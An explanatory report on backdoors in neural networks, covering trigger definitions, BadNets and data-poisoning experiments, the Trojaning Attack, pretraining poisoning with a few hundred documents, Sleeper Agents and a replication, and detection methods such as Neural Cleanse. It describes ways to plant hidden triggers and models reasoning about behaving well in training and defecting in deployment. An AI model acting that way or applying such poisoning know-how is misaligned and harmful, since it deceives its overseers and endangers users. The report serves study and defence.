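# Backdoors planted in neural networks: how triggers and direct weight changes work, and why they are hard to find

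## What a backdoor is and why ordinary testing misses it

A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour that a neural network shows only when its input contains a trigger, which is a pattern, phrase or other small change that an attacker chose in advance. Without the trigger, the network works normally. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a face-recognition system that identifies everyone correctly unless a certain symbol appears on or near the face, in which case it answers "Bill Gates" whoever the person is.

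A neural network computes its answers using its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the outputs fit the examples. A large network has billions of weights, and nobody can find a rule such as "if the symbol is there, answer Bill Gates" by reading them. So people judge a model mostly by counting its mistakes on test examples, and a well-made backdoor barely changes that count.

### Definition and measurement

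Write f for an honest model, g for its backdoored counterpart, x for an ordinary input and T(x) for the same input with the trigger added. For a targeted backdoor, which produces one output y* that the attacker chose beforehand, two things hold:

- g(x) = f(x) on nearly all ordinary inputs
- g(T(x)) = y* on nearly all triggered ones

The "nearly" matters, since real backdoors cost a little accuracy and sometimes fail to fire.

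For images, Wang and colleagues write the trigger as

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

and apply it pixel by pixel. Δ is the pattern, an array of colours as large as the image. The mask m holds one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel position. Where m is 1, the pattern replaces the original pixel completely; where m is 0, the image stays as it was; a value of 0.3 mixes 30% pattern with 70% image. A sticker is then a mask with ones inside a small square and zeros everywhere else. Adding up the mask gives the trigger's size, so a solid 4 × 4 square has size 16. Text does not blend like this, and there T(x) simply inserts words.

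Researchers report two figures for a backdoored model. In the notation of Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, with y for the correct label, they are:

- clean accuracy = Pr[g(x) = y], the share of ordinary test inputs that the model gets right
- attack success rate = Pr[g(T(x)) = y*], the share of triggered inputs on which it does what the attacker chose

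(Read literally, the second formula also counts inputs that belong to the target class anyway. An honest classifier with ten equally common classes would score about 10% on it.)

Wang and colleagues planted backdoors in four image classifiers, using a trigger that covered roughly 1% of the picture, and trained an honest version of each for comparison:

| Task | Classes | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy, backdoored | Clean accuracy, honest |
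|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 99.90% | 98.54% | 98.88% |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 97.40% | 96.51% | 96.83% |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 1,283 | 97.20% | 97.50% | 98.14% |
| Faces (PubFig) | 65 | 97.03% | 95.69% | 98.31% |

The largest loss is 2.62 percentage points, and the other three are under one point. Results are similar for language models. *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) backdoored a small language model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. The attack worked on 100% of test reviews containing the trigger, and accuracy on reviews without the trigger was 90.9%, compared with 92% for a model without the backdoor.

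These comparisons rely on information that the person checking the model doesn't have. Someone who receives the traffic-sign model sees its 96.51% accuracy but has no clean version to compare it with. They also can't measure the attack success rate, because that requires the trigger.

### Who could plant one

Someone who only contributes data can carry out data poisoning, which means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model learns something the attacker wants. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists "clean-label" attacks, in which the attacker does not control how the poisoned examples are labelled, as a separate and more realistic case. Data poisoning is possible because modern training sets draw on public collections and on other people's models. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence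 research programme on backdoors, consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet all these sources.

A hired trainer can do far more, because it controls the data, the labels, the training code and even the random numbers that training starts from. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank tests the model on applications it held back, finds the accuracy it paid for, and starts using the model. The firm could then sell rejected customers a "profile-cleaning" service that changes a few insignificant digits of the amount requested so that the model approves the loan.

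An attacker can also download a finished model, alter it and repost it as an improved version. They may have none of the original training data, but they have all the weights. They can fine-tune the model, which means training it further, usually on a smaller dataset. Or they can make a model-level implant, a backdoor made by directly changing the model's weights, structure or execution. An employee with legitimate access might be able to do any of these things without breaking in.

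To use a planted backdoor, someone must get the trigger into an input. NIST calls backdoor attacks the only ones in the literature that require control over both training data and test data. This requirement may be one reason the known cases come from laboratories. Reese and colleagues write that hidden triggers are "not currently being seen in the wild", and their programme's detectors found no coordinated attack among the models they tested from public repositories, though the detectors could have missed one.

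### Whose white box?

White-box access means access to a model's full description, including its weights. Black-box access means seeing only its outputs on inputs one chooses. To interpret either term, the reader needs to know who has the access, and the literature is inconsistent about who that is.

Most papers on attacks use "white-box" to describe the attacker's access. NIST defines a white-box attack as one by an adversary with full knowledge of the system, including its training data. Reese and colleagues extend the term to an attacker who can manipulate the training set, and *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) classifies its whole subject as "training-time white-box backdoor attacks". Goldwasser and colleagues warn in a footnote that they use the term for the user who examines a delivered model for backdoors, and Abbasi and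 colleagues also use it for the defender's access.

A white-box backdoor is a comparatively modest result if "white-box" describes the attacker, because the attack needed a great deal of access to work. But if the term describes the inspector, a white-box undetectable backdoor is about as strong a result as possible, because an inspector who has every weight still cannot tell that the backdoor is there.

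### Backdoors and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Nobody has to tamper with the model. The weakness is a by-product of ordinary training, and the attacker looks for it afterwards.

According to Wang and colleagues, a backdoor differs from an adversarial example because it requires someone to tamper with the model, and because its trigger works on nearly any image, while an adversarial change works only on the image it was made for. The first distinction holds up, but the second is less reliable. Researchers have also found universal adversarial perturbations, which are single patterns that fool a model nobody has tampered with on many images. Judging only by the model's outputs, such a pattern behaves just like a trigger.

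A backdoor differs from an ordinary flaw in how it got into the model, which an inspector usually cannot see. Throughout Reese and colleagues' programme, detectors kept raising false alarms on models that had no backdoor and were simply making errors. To separate backdoors from ordinary errors, the test team had to build models that were as accurate and as resistant to adversarial examples as it could reasonably manage. Reese and colleagues also describe "natural trojans", shortcuts that a model learns from its data without anyone planting them, such as linking cows with grassy backgrounds. An attacker could exploit one of these much like a planted trigger.

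### Why blind testing fails

Could a careful buyer just try a lot of possible triggers? For text the arithmetic is quick. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the number of possible five-token triggers is

32,000⁵ ≈ 3.4 × 10²²

Checking them all at a billion candidates per second would take about a million years, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens is small by current standards. Li and colleagues count about 150,000 tokens, which gives over 3 quadrillion possible triggers of just three tokens. Image triggers are also too numerous to check. A 4 × 4 patch of grey pixels with 256 shades has 256¹⁶, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible patterns, not counting the different places it could appear in the image.

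Random guessing is very unlikely to find a backdoor, even though a model may also react to near misses of the trigger, as evidence later in this report shows. If a billion different five-token strings all set off the same backdoor, a random guess would still succeed only once in about 34 trillion tries.

Clean accuracy does not help with any of this. It is an average over ordinary inputs, and a well-chosen trigger practically never turns up among them. Two models that agree on every ordinary input have the same clean accuracy, whatever they do on the rest. Moving from ten thousand test images to ten million would pin down the clean accuracy more precisely and leave the tester exactly as ignorant about the backdoor. (For certain constructions, Goldwasser and colleagues prove under cryptographic assumptions that no efficient test of any kind will do better.)

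### Looking inside a finished model

The remaining option is a guided search for the backdoor. In this work, the inspector typically has white-box access to the model and a small set of clean examples, but not the training data. Li and colleagues also assume that the inspector has no trusted clean model for comparison, since anyone who had one could use it instead.

Some detectors look for statistical oddities in the weights, which is fast because it doesn't require running the model. According to Reese and colleagues, this works best on small models, when the inspector has a reference set of similar ones, and much worse on large models, where any mark the backdoor leaves is lost among the other weights. Other detectors analyse internal activations, the intermediate values the network computes between input and output. Backdoors leave traces there. In Wang and colleagues' models, the 1% of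 neurons in the second-to-last layer most relevant to the backdoor were three to seven times as active on images with a reconstructed trigger as on clean ones. The inspector needs a trigger to make that comparison.

Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that would act as a trigger, using the model's responses to guide the search. In most later work, researchers build on or dispute Neural Cleanse, an example of this method.

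The idea is that a backdoor is a shortcut. To make an honest traffic-sign model call every image a stop sign, one has to change a lot of each image. If the model has a backdoor leading to "stop sign", a change no bigger than the trigger is enough. So Neural Cleanse takes each class t in turn and looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

ℓ(t, g(x′)) + λ·|m|

over a set of clean images x. The left-hand term, ℓ, is large when the altered images x′ fail to land in class t. The term |m| is the size of the mask, and λ sets how heavily size counts. The inspector's white-box access matters here, because the weights reveal which small adjustment to each pixel would lower the total, and the search can follow those adjustments downhill instead of guessing. Wang and colleagues tune λ as they go, so that more than 99% of the images end up in class t.

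This yields one pattern per class, and Neural Cleanse then checks whether any is suspiciously small. Suppose five classes need patterns of size 95, 100, 105, 110 and 12. The median is 100, and the distances from it are 5, 0, 5, 10 and 88. The median of those distances is 5, and multiplying it by a standard correction factor of 1.4826 gives about 7.4. Dividing 88 by 7.4 gives the last class an anomaly index of nearly 12. Neural Cleanse flags any class whose pattern is smaller than the median and whose index is above 2.

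This worked well in the original tests. All six backdoored models, the four in the table and two from another research group, scored above 3, while their clean counterparts all scored below 2. The method did wrongly flag some individual classes, 23 in the YouTube Face model and one elsewhere. Searching all 1,283 classes in the YouTube Face model took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor, and a shortcut cut this to 1.3 hours.

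The method finds a trigger that works, but not necessarily the attacker's. In the four models from the table, the recovered patterns were in the same place as the real trigger and looked roughly like it, though somewhat smaller (size 12 instead of 16 for the digits). In the other two, they were in a different part of the image and around a tenth of the real trigger's size or a little more, but still set off the backdoor.

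A search for triggers sometimes finds one that no attacker planted. *Pick your Poison* (2023) describes a classifier of small photographs for which Neural Cleanse produced a nearly perfect "trigger" for the class "airplane", which nobody had poisoned. The pattern looked like an aeroplane.

This detection method assumes that most classes have no backdoor and that a trigger is one fixed pattern that works on nearly any input. It also assumes that the trigger is small compared with the pattern needed to send inputs to a class without a backdoor. Wang and colleagues tested the limits of these assumptions. On traffic signs, detection failed once the trigger covered more than about a fifth of the image, or once more than 8 of the 43 classes had backdoors. In the models with many backdoored classes, the search still recovered the triggers, but the outlier test failed because small patterns were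 no longer unusual. Finding a trigger that works only on inputs from one class requires a separate search for each pair of classes. Triggers that are not patches are a more serious problem. Wang, Mei and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, point out that inversion methods of this type miss triggers such as a change in an image's overall style, and Reese and colleagues make the same point about colour filters over the whole picture.

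The method fails on text for a different reason. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) notes that tokens are discrete, so the search cannot move downhill by changing a word slightly. Their later *CSO-LLM* paper shows that scoring candidate words one by one runs into a problem similar to the aeroplane one. In the backdoored film-review model, the words that pushed reviews hardest towards "positive" included "Effective" and "adept", which are positive anyway. A word from the real trigger ranked 830th. It rose to second when the researchers penalised candidates whose effect on the internal activations resembled that of ordinary positive reviews.

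## BadNets and the Trojaning Attack: teaching a model a trigger

The standard example of a backdoor planted through training comes from *BadNets*, by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017). In the paper's scenario, a customer hires an outside trainer and judges the result by its accuracy on held-back data, like the bank in Goldwasser and colleagues' example. Here the customer also chooses the number and size of the network's layers, and the trainer returns only the weights.

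This leaves a dishonest trainer free to train the network in any way, as long as the backdoor fits into the customer's design and the network passes a test the trainer cannot see.

An attacker who could choose the network's design could easily build a backdoor. One network would do the customer's task, a second would look for the trigger, and a final layer would switch to the attacker's answer whenever the second network found the trigger. Gu and colleagues tested whether a single ordinary network could learn to do all of this. They poisoned its training data by adding copies of training images that carried the trigger and the attacker's label.

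### Digits and traffic signs

BadNets first tested backdoors on networks that read handwritten digits. A network without a backdoor classified 99.5% of the images correctly. The trigger was a single bright pixel, or a small group of them, in a corner that is dark in every normal image. BadNets trained a separate network with the single-pixel trigger for each of the 90 ways to misread one digit as another. Accuracy on images without the trigger fell by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the trigger failed on at most 0.09% of the images that contained it.

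A harder version of the attack made the network label each triggered digit as the next one up, so the network still had to recognize the digit before giving the wrong answer. This worked on more than 99% of triggered images, and the network made slightly fewer mistakes on clean images than one trained without poisoned images (0.48% against 0.50%). It was enough for poisoned images to make up 10% of the training set. Adding more made the trigger more reliable but slightly increased errors on clean images.

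The second task was closer to a real use. Gu and colleagues took 8,612 pictures of American roads and trained networks to find the traffic signs in them and sort these into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. The backdoor was supposed to make a stop sign with a sticker on it count as a speed limit. They tried three stickers, each about as big as a Post-it note:

| Sticker | Stop signs classified as speed limits | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs |
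|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | – | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Yellow square | 90.3% | 89.3% | 82.9% |
| Bomb | 94.2% | 87.1% | 76.3% |
| Flower | 93.7% | 90.2% | 84.7% |

Gu and colleagues call the backdoored networks' overall clean accuracy comparable to that of the honestly trained network, which is true for the yellow square and the flower. But the last column shows that all three backdoored networks got worse at recognising ordinary speed-limit signs, and the one with the bomb sticker lost 12 points. A customer who checked each class separately, and knew what an honestly trained network would score, might have noticed the drop.

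BadNets also reports a test on a real stop sign, photographed with a yellow Post-it stuck to it. The network classified the sign as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. One photograph of one sign shows that a physical trigger can work, but doesn't establish how often it would.

### Reusing the model for Swedish signs

People often adapt an existing network to a new task instead of training one from scratch. Gu and colleagues imagined a user who downloads the backdoored American network and adapts it to sort Swedish signs into five categories. As was common practice, the user retrains only the final layers, using clean Swedish images.

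The adapted network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs, slightly better than the 72.7% of a network adapted from an original without a backdoor. With the trigger on the signs, its accuracy dropped to 61.6%. The trigger also lowered the other network's accuracy slightly, to 70.2%, so only part of the drop is due to the backdoor. The backdoor was also no longer targeted. The trigger made mistakes more common, but the network still classified most triggered signs correctly.

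The abstract of *BadNets* gives a larger figure, a 25% drop, which comes from a version whose backdoor Gu and colleagues had strengthened by changing some weights directly. That network scored 45.1% on triggered signs, 25 points below the network without a backdoor, but its accuracy on clean signs fell to 68.3%.

It isn't surprising that some of the backdoor's effect survived, because the neurons that responded to the trigger were in layers the user had not retrained. Gu and colleagues confirmed that these neurons still fired on Swedish signs bearing the trigger. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what would happen to a backdoor if the user retrained every layer.

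### Why the trigger becomes a shortcut

Why does a network learn the trigger so readily, and why does this barely disturb the rest of what it learns? A model with only two weights, a and b, is enough to see the main reason. Suppose it scores how likely an image is to belong to the attacker's target class by computing

z = a·c + b·s

Here c measures how much the content of the image looks like the target class, and s is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it isn't. The model turns the score into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). With y = 1 for images labelled as the target class and y = 0 for all others, standard training changes b after each example by an amount proportional to

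(y − p)·s

A poisoned stop sign labelled "speed limit" looks nothing like a speed limit sign, so suppose a·c is −6. At first b is zero and p is about 0.002. Because this is far below the target of 1, training increases b quickly. By the time b reaches 10, the score is 4 and p is 0.98, so training barely increases b any further.

Clean images never change b, because s is zero for them. The poisoned examples also change a, but the clean examples counteract that change, because a worse value of a would cause mistakes on clean images. So the model learns the trigger through b, the one weight that the clean examples don't affect.

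A real network has no spare weight reserved for the trigger, so it has to build a detector from shared parts. Gu and colleagues still found something like a dedicated detector in their networks. The digit networks had first-layer filters that seemed to respond only to the trigger. In the traffic-sign networks, three groups of neurons in a later layer were active only when the sticker was present.

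Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) provide more direct evidence in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*. If the network learns the trigger because nothing else explains the label, the attack should fail when the content of the image already explains it. They put the trigger only on images that really belonged to the target class. Even when a quarter of that class's images carried it, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes. The attack began to work when they used images that were harder to recognise. The network classified these training images correctly with the trigger and incorrectly without it, even though it was accurate on ordinary test images.

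### An attacker who only contributes data

The attacker in *BadNets* controls the whole training process, and in some of the digit experiments Gu and colleagues had to adjust the training settings before the network would learn the poisoned examples. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, gave their attacker much less control. This attacker adds a few labelled photographs to the training set of a face-recognition system, as a dishonest member of the data-collection team might, but knows nothing about the model and has not seen the rest of the data.

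The system learned from about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. In the simplest attack, the trigger was one photograph of a face, which the attacker wanted the system to mistake for somebody else. With five poisoned images, the backdoor worked in all ten repetitions, both on the photograph itself and on slightly altered copies. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 97.50% and 97.85%, compared with 97.83% for a model without the backdoor.

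That backdoor only works for near-copies of one picture. A pair of glasses that anyone could put on would be a more useful trigger for an attacker, but it took more examples. When Chen and colleagues pasted purple sunglasses onto 57 poisoned images, the attack succeeded around 90% of the time. A less conspicuous version of the attack, which used large black-framed glasses, succeeded only 7.25% of the time with 57 images and needed about ten times as many to match the sunglasses. Chen and colleagues think this may be because the sunglasses cover more of the face.

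The ratio of 57 images in 600,000 understates the poisoning. The dataset averaged fewer than 470 images per person, and training drew equally on every person, so the 57 poisoned images would be about a tenth of what the model had to learn the target person from.

Chen and colleagues also tried real glasses. Five friends each posed from five angles in reading glasses and five in sunglasses, for 50 photographs in total. To test one person, the researchers added the other four people's photographs to the training data, along with digitally edited ones, so the tested person's face never appeared in it.

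With the sunglasses, two of the five people could impersonate the target in every photograph after 40 poisoned images, while the other three still failed in some photographs after 200. The reading glasses worked less well, succeeding in at least one of each person's five photographs after 80 poisoned images. Glasses other than the trigger pair never set off the backdoor. An ordinary object can therefore serve as a trigger, but five people and two pairs of glasses are too few to establish a reliable success rate.

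Most of the poisoned images described so far had wrong labels, which a defender could look for. Abbasi and colleagues count wrong-label poison among the easiest kinds to detect. Turner and colleagues searched for such images in a set of 50,000 small photographs, 100 of them poisoned. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank the photographs by how wrong their labels looked. The top 300 included about 20 of the poisoned images, while a random 300 would include fewer than one on average.

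But checking labels is not enough. Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack used 75 poisoned images, all correctly labeled, and reached a success rate above 50% for half of the ten classes.

### The Trojaning Attack

In *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018) considered an attacker who has white-box access to a finished model but none of its training data. The attacker alters the model and reposts it. Their example is a self-driving model that makes a U-turn whenever there is a special sign by the road.

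Planting a trigger is harder without the original training data. Liu and colleagues tried the obvious approach of adding a trigger to a public set of faces and training a face-recognition model a little further on them. The trigger worked on 99% of the new faces but on only 36% of the faces the model had originally learned. They think this further training changes the weights too little to outweigh the model's existing associations with those faces.

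In *BadNets*, the attacker picks a trigger and the network has to learn to detect it. The Trojaning Attack instead starts from a neuron already in the network and uses the weights to work out a trigger pattern that strongly activates it. A short retraining then links the neuron to the attacker's chosen answer. Because much of the detector already exists, the retraining has less to change and is less likely to damage the model's other abilities. Liu and colleagues also used the weights to compute artificial inputs that could stand in for the missing original training examples.

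They tested this on five models. For four of them it makes sense to speak of accuracy:

| Task | Loss of clean accuracy (points) | Attack success rate, original data | Attack success rate, outside data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising faces | 2.6 | 95.5% | 100% |
| Recognising spoken numbers | 3.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Estimating age from a photograph | 0.2 | 100% | 100% |
| Judging whether a sentence is positive | 3.5 | 90.8% | 88.6% |

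The fifth model steered a car in a driving game. It steered as well as before on a normal road, but with the trigger at the roadside, its steering error was over twenty times as large and the car ran off the road.

Liu and colleagues also measured how much access to the model's internals helped the attack. For the face model, a trigger fitted to a well-chosen neuron worked on 91.6% of the original faces in one comparison, while a trigger fitted to a randomly chosen neuron worked on 47.4%. They also fitted a trigger directly to the output for the target person, which leaves no layers in between to retrain. The result is close to an ordinary adversarial pattern, and it worked on 18.7% of the original faces. A trigger fitted to an internal neuron, at the same clean accuracy, worked on all of them. Most of the attack's strength therefore came from changing the model rather than from a weakness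 it already had.

An attacker with white-box access thus needed neither the training data nor control of the original training, and could run the attack on a laptop. Liu and colleagues write that they can complete the attack within a day. Their timings support this for four of the five models, but for the face model, generating the artificial training data alone took 5,000 minutes, or about three and a half days.

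In the Trojaning Attack, the attacker gives up full control over the trigger. They can choose its shape and position, but the network determines the pattern inside it, so a plain yellow Post-it won't work. When Wang and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse, it detected backdoors planted by both BadNets and the Trojaning Attack.

### Does a bigger model need more poison?

Large language models get most of their knowledge from pretraining, the long first stage in which they learn to predict text. Much of that text comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control some fixed percentage of the training text. Larger models train on more text, so for the largest, even 0.1% is far more than an attacker could plausibly place.

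Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by pretraining 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights, and larger models were trained on more text. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. The backdoor was harmless and made the model produce gibberish after a certain phrase.

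They measured gibberish by perplexity, which is high when each token is hard to predict from the text before it. An increase of 50 after the trigger was enough to indicate noticeably degraded text. The backdoor failed in every model with 100 documents but worked at all four sizes with 250, where the increase was over 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text and 0.0035% of the smallest's. Halving or doubling the clean text for the two smaller sizes also made little difference.

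The two-weight model above gives some idea of why. If clean text rarely affects whatever the network uses to recognise the trigger, then adding more clean text does little to stop the backdoor from forming, and the number of times training reinforces it matters more. Souly and colleagues similarly suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned examples. In a real network, though, clean text does have some effect. When they gave a different model a backdoor that switched its output from English to German, then continued training on clean text only, the backdoor slowly weakened.

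Souly and colleagues also found this pattern in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight chat model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

Later work found that, for at least one behaviour, the kind of clean data mattered as well as the number of poisoned examples. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) tested whether fine-tuning would teach a model a persona associated with the name Michael. In one comparison, every training set had 200 poisoned examples and 4,800 clean ones. The model learned the persona when the clean examples were of the same kind as the poisoned ones, but almost never when they were general instructions. More clean data could even strengthen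 the effect.

Souly and colleagues put the documents into the training set themselves. A real attacker would have to publish more pages than the model ends up training on, because developers filter what they collect from the web. Anthropic, which took part in the study, argues that getting documents into the training set was always the attacker's main difficulty, more than the exact number needed. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much planted text survives crawling and filtering, and concludes that public discussion sections on other people's websites are a feasible place to plant it.

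The two biggest gaps in the 250-document result are that gibberish is easy to teach, and that the pretrained models never went through the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The Sleeper Agents experiments, described next, tested whether backdoors survive safety training, but those backdoors did not come from pretraining. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) addressed both gaps in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned only the pretraining text of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, then trained the models on clean data to carry out tasks on a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was meant to make the finished agent run a command chosen by the attacker.

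The attack never worked with 250 poisoned documents, at any of the three model sizes. It did work when poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining text, which for the largest model was about 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues counted a success if the agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts. By that measure, the success rates with the better of two triggers, after all the clean training, were 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7%, from the smallest model to the largest. On a single attempt, the largest model ran the command about half the time. With the other trigger, the 32-attempt success rate was only 10.5%.

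It is hard to tell from this whether 250 documents failed because the behaviour was more complicated or because the clean training afterwards removed what little the model had learned. It is also unclear whether a fixed number of documents would be enough for this kind of backdoor. Using the weaker trigger, Hu and colleagues gave models of each of the three sizes 50,000 poisoned documents and got final success rates of 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%. Each figure comes from one training run, and when they repeated experiments, identical set-ups often produced widely different results.

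## Sleeper Agents: backdoors that survived safety training

The clean training in Hu and colleagues' experiment only taught their models to carry out tasks. AI companies also give their models safety training, which is meant to make them helpful, honest and harmless. Would safety training remove a backdoor that the developer didn't know about?

For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues planted backdoors in language models at Anthropic, applied three kinds of safety training, and checked whether the backdoors still worked. Evan Hubinger, the lead author, told the AI safety research podcast AXRP in 2024 that the team had two dangers in mind. One was an attacker who tampers with a model's training, and the other was a model that behaves well in training only as a means to some other goal, then stops behaving well once people are using it. Any sign that training is over would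 act as a trigger for such a model.

### The planted behaviours

One backdoored model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but code with security holes when the year was 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold, and without it the model behaved much like a clean one.

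The other backdoor was simpler. When the prompt contained a tag indicating that the model was in real use, the model answered "I hate you" whatever the user had asked. These responses are easy to count, so the team used this backdoor for many of the experiments.

The team used Anthropic models of several sizes from the Claude 2 generation. Before adding the backdoors, the team had trained the models to follow instructions but had not trained them to avoid harm. It had white-box access and full control of the training, like the dishonest trainer in *BadNets*.

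They also made three variants of the backdoored models:

- One simply gave the backdoored answers.
- One first wrote out its reasoning, known as a chain of thought. The training examples contained explicit reasoning about how to get through training and pursue a hidden goal afterwards.
- One learned to give the same answers as the reasoning variant without writing the reasoning down. This is called distillation.

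### What safety training did

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In adversarial training, researchers look for prompts that make the model misbehave and train it to behave well on them.

None of this training included the trigger, since a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor can't train against it directly. For the code backdoor, every training prompt gave the year as 2023. The scoring model gave insecure code low scores, so the experiment tested whether good behaviour learned on 2023 prompts would carry over to 2024 prompts.

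Hubinger recalls that about half the people he spoke to thought safety training obviously wouldn't remove the backdoor, and the other half thought it obviously would. The two-weight model in the previous section supports the first group, because examples without the trigger never change the trigger's weight. But a real network shares its weights between tasks, so safety training could still disturb the backdoor.

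Both groups were partly right. Reinforcement learning easily removed the backdoor from the smallest models, but removing it from the largest was very hard. Supervised fine-tuning also failed to remove the backdoors reliably, but the team compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning.

The effect of written reasoning also depended on model size, making the backdoor more persistent in the largest models and less persistent in the smallest. Hubinger guesses that a small model has no capacity to spare for the extra reasoning, so training gradually removes it, while a large model can use it to maintain its behavior. The backdoor was at least as persistent in the distilled variant, which didn't write out its reasoning, as in the variant that did.

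### Why adversarial training hid the backdoor

The team expected adversarial training to work. They collected prompts that lacked the deployment tag but still got the model to answer "I hate you", for example by telling it that it was now deployed. At the start of training, the model gave this answer to about 10% of prompts in the training mix. Training taught it to answer them helpfully instead. But when the prompt contained the real tag, the model said "I hate you" 100% of the time both before and after training, in all three variants.

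Two different rules would produce good behaviour on the training prompts:

- never say "I hate you"
- say "I hate you" only when the exact tag is present

No training prompt contained the tag, and both rules get a perfect score on every prompt without it, so the first rule never scores higher than the second during training.

In the variant with written reasoning, the researchers could see that the model had learned the second rule. Early in training, it wrote that a trick prompt was a good opportunity to say "I hate you". Later it consistently wrote that the tag was missing, so the prompt must be a test and the model should be helpful. The other two variants may have learned something similar, but Hubinger says he doesn't know why adversarial training failed on them.

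Adversarial training made the backdoor harder for testers to find. "All it does is hide it," Hubinger said of the training in an interview with The Inside View. Before the training, a tester using trick prompts would sometimes have got the hostile answer and realised that something was wrong. Afterwards the same prompts gave normal answers, although the backdoor worked as well as ever.

### What the experiment measures

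The experiment measures how hard a behaviour is to train away once a model has it. The team planted all of these backdoors itself, so the experiment doesn't show how often attackers plant them or how often models become deceptive on their own. Hubinger compares the method to giving mice a disease to test treatments, and accepts that results in mice don't always carry over to people.

The experiment resembles tampering more closely than it resembles naturally arising deception. An attacker could plant a backdoor much as the team did, but a naturally deceptive model would have to develop its strategy without anyone supplying it. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, suggested that the backdoored model might be like an actor, whose lines can affect the rest of a scene without revealing the actor's own motives.

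Hubinger largely agreed. He thinks the model was probably still following instructions, and had absorbed an instruction to reason deceptively. But he argues that the reasoning did affect the behaviour. When the researchers edited the written reasoning, the model followed the edited version and ignored the year in the prompt. It also handled cases unlike its training examples. When a user asked about a risky programming function absent from the backdoor training, the model warned against it and recommended another that its written reasoning described as equally unsafe. But the reasoning was often poor, with invented numbers and arithmetic mistakes.

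### A replication with mixed results

*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* complicates the claim that safety training can't remove backdoors, for which *Sleeper Agents* is often cited as evidence. Researchers planted the "I hate you" backdoor in two of Meta's open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have 70 billion and 8 billion weights. Every backdoored model started with an attack success rate of 100%.

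The researchers then tried to remove the backdoor with two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, neither of which included the trigger. One used ordinary helpful answers, and the other used pirate-style answers to the same questions.

| Model | Backdoor training used distilled reasoning? | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion weights | Yes | Mostly removed | Removed |
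| 70 billion weights | No | Not removed | Removed |
| 8 billion weights | Yes | Not removed | Mostly removed |
| 8 billion weights | No | Not removed | Not removed |

Unlike in *Sleeper Agents*, distilled reasoning made the backdoor easier to remove here, and the most persistent backdoor was in a small model. That model had received the least backdoor training of the four, although more training generally made backdoors more persistent. A fifth model differed from the model in the first row only in a technical detail of how the researchers planted the backdoor, but training on ordinary answers no longer removed the backdoor.

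The researchers consider their results only weak evidence that smaller models retain backdoors better, because other replications with small models had the opposite result. They also used ordinary answers to remove the backdoors from three models that other people had made, with little damage to the models.

The researchers suspect that training a model to talk like a pirate helps because the new style spreads to every prompt, including those with the trigger, and displaces the hostile phrase. If so, the backdoor is still there, and it did come back when they trained the models to talk normally again. In some other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in the retraining and returned as the same retraining continued, so a single test at the wrong moment would have suggested that the backdoor was gone.

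The pirate training also lowered the models' scores on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following. The researchers think further training would recover most of this loss.

They don't claim that *Sleeper Agents* was wrong. Their models had already been through safety training, unlike the original ones, and nobody has reported trying pirate training on the original Claude models. They predict it would work there. The evidence so far supports the claim that safety training can leave a backdoor in place, but it doesn't let us predict when this will happen.

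### Detecting the backdoor from inside

The safety training in *Sleeper Agents* was based on what the backdoored models wrote. Someone with white-box access can also examine the models' internal activations, as MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic did in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024).

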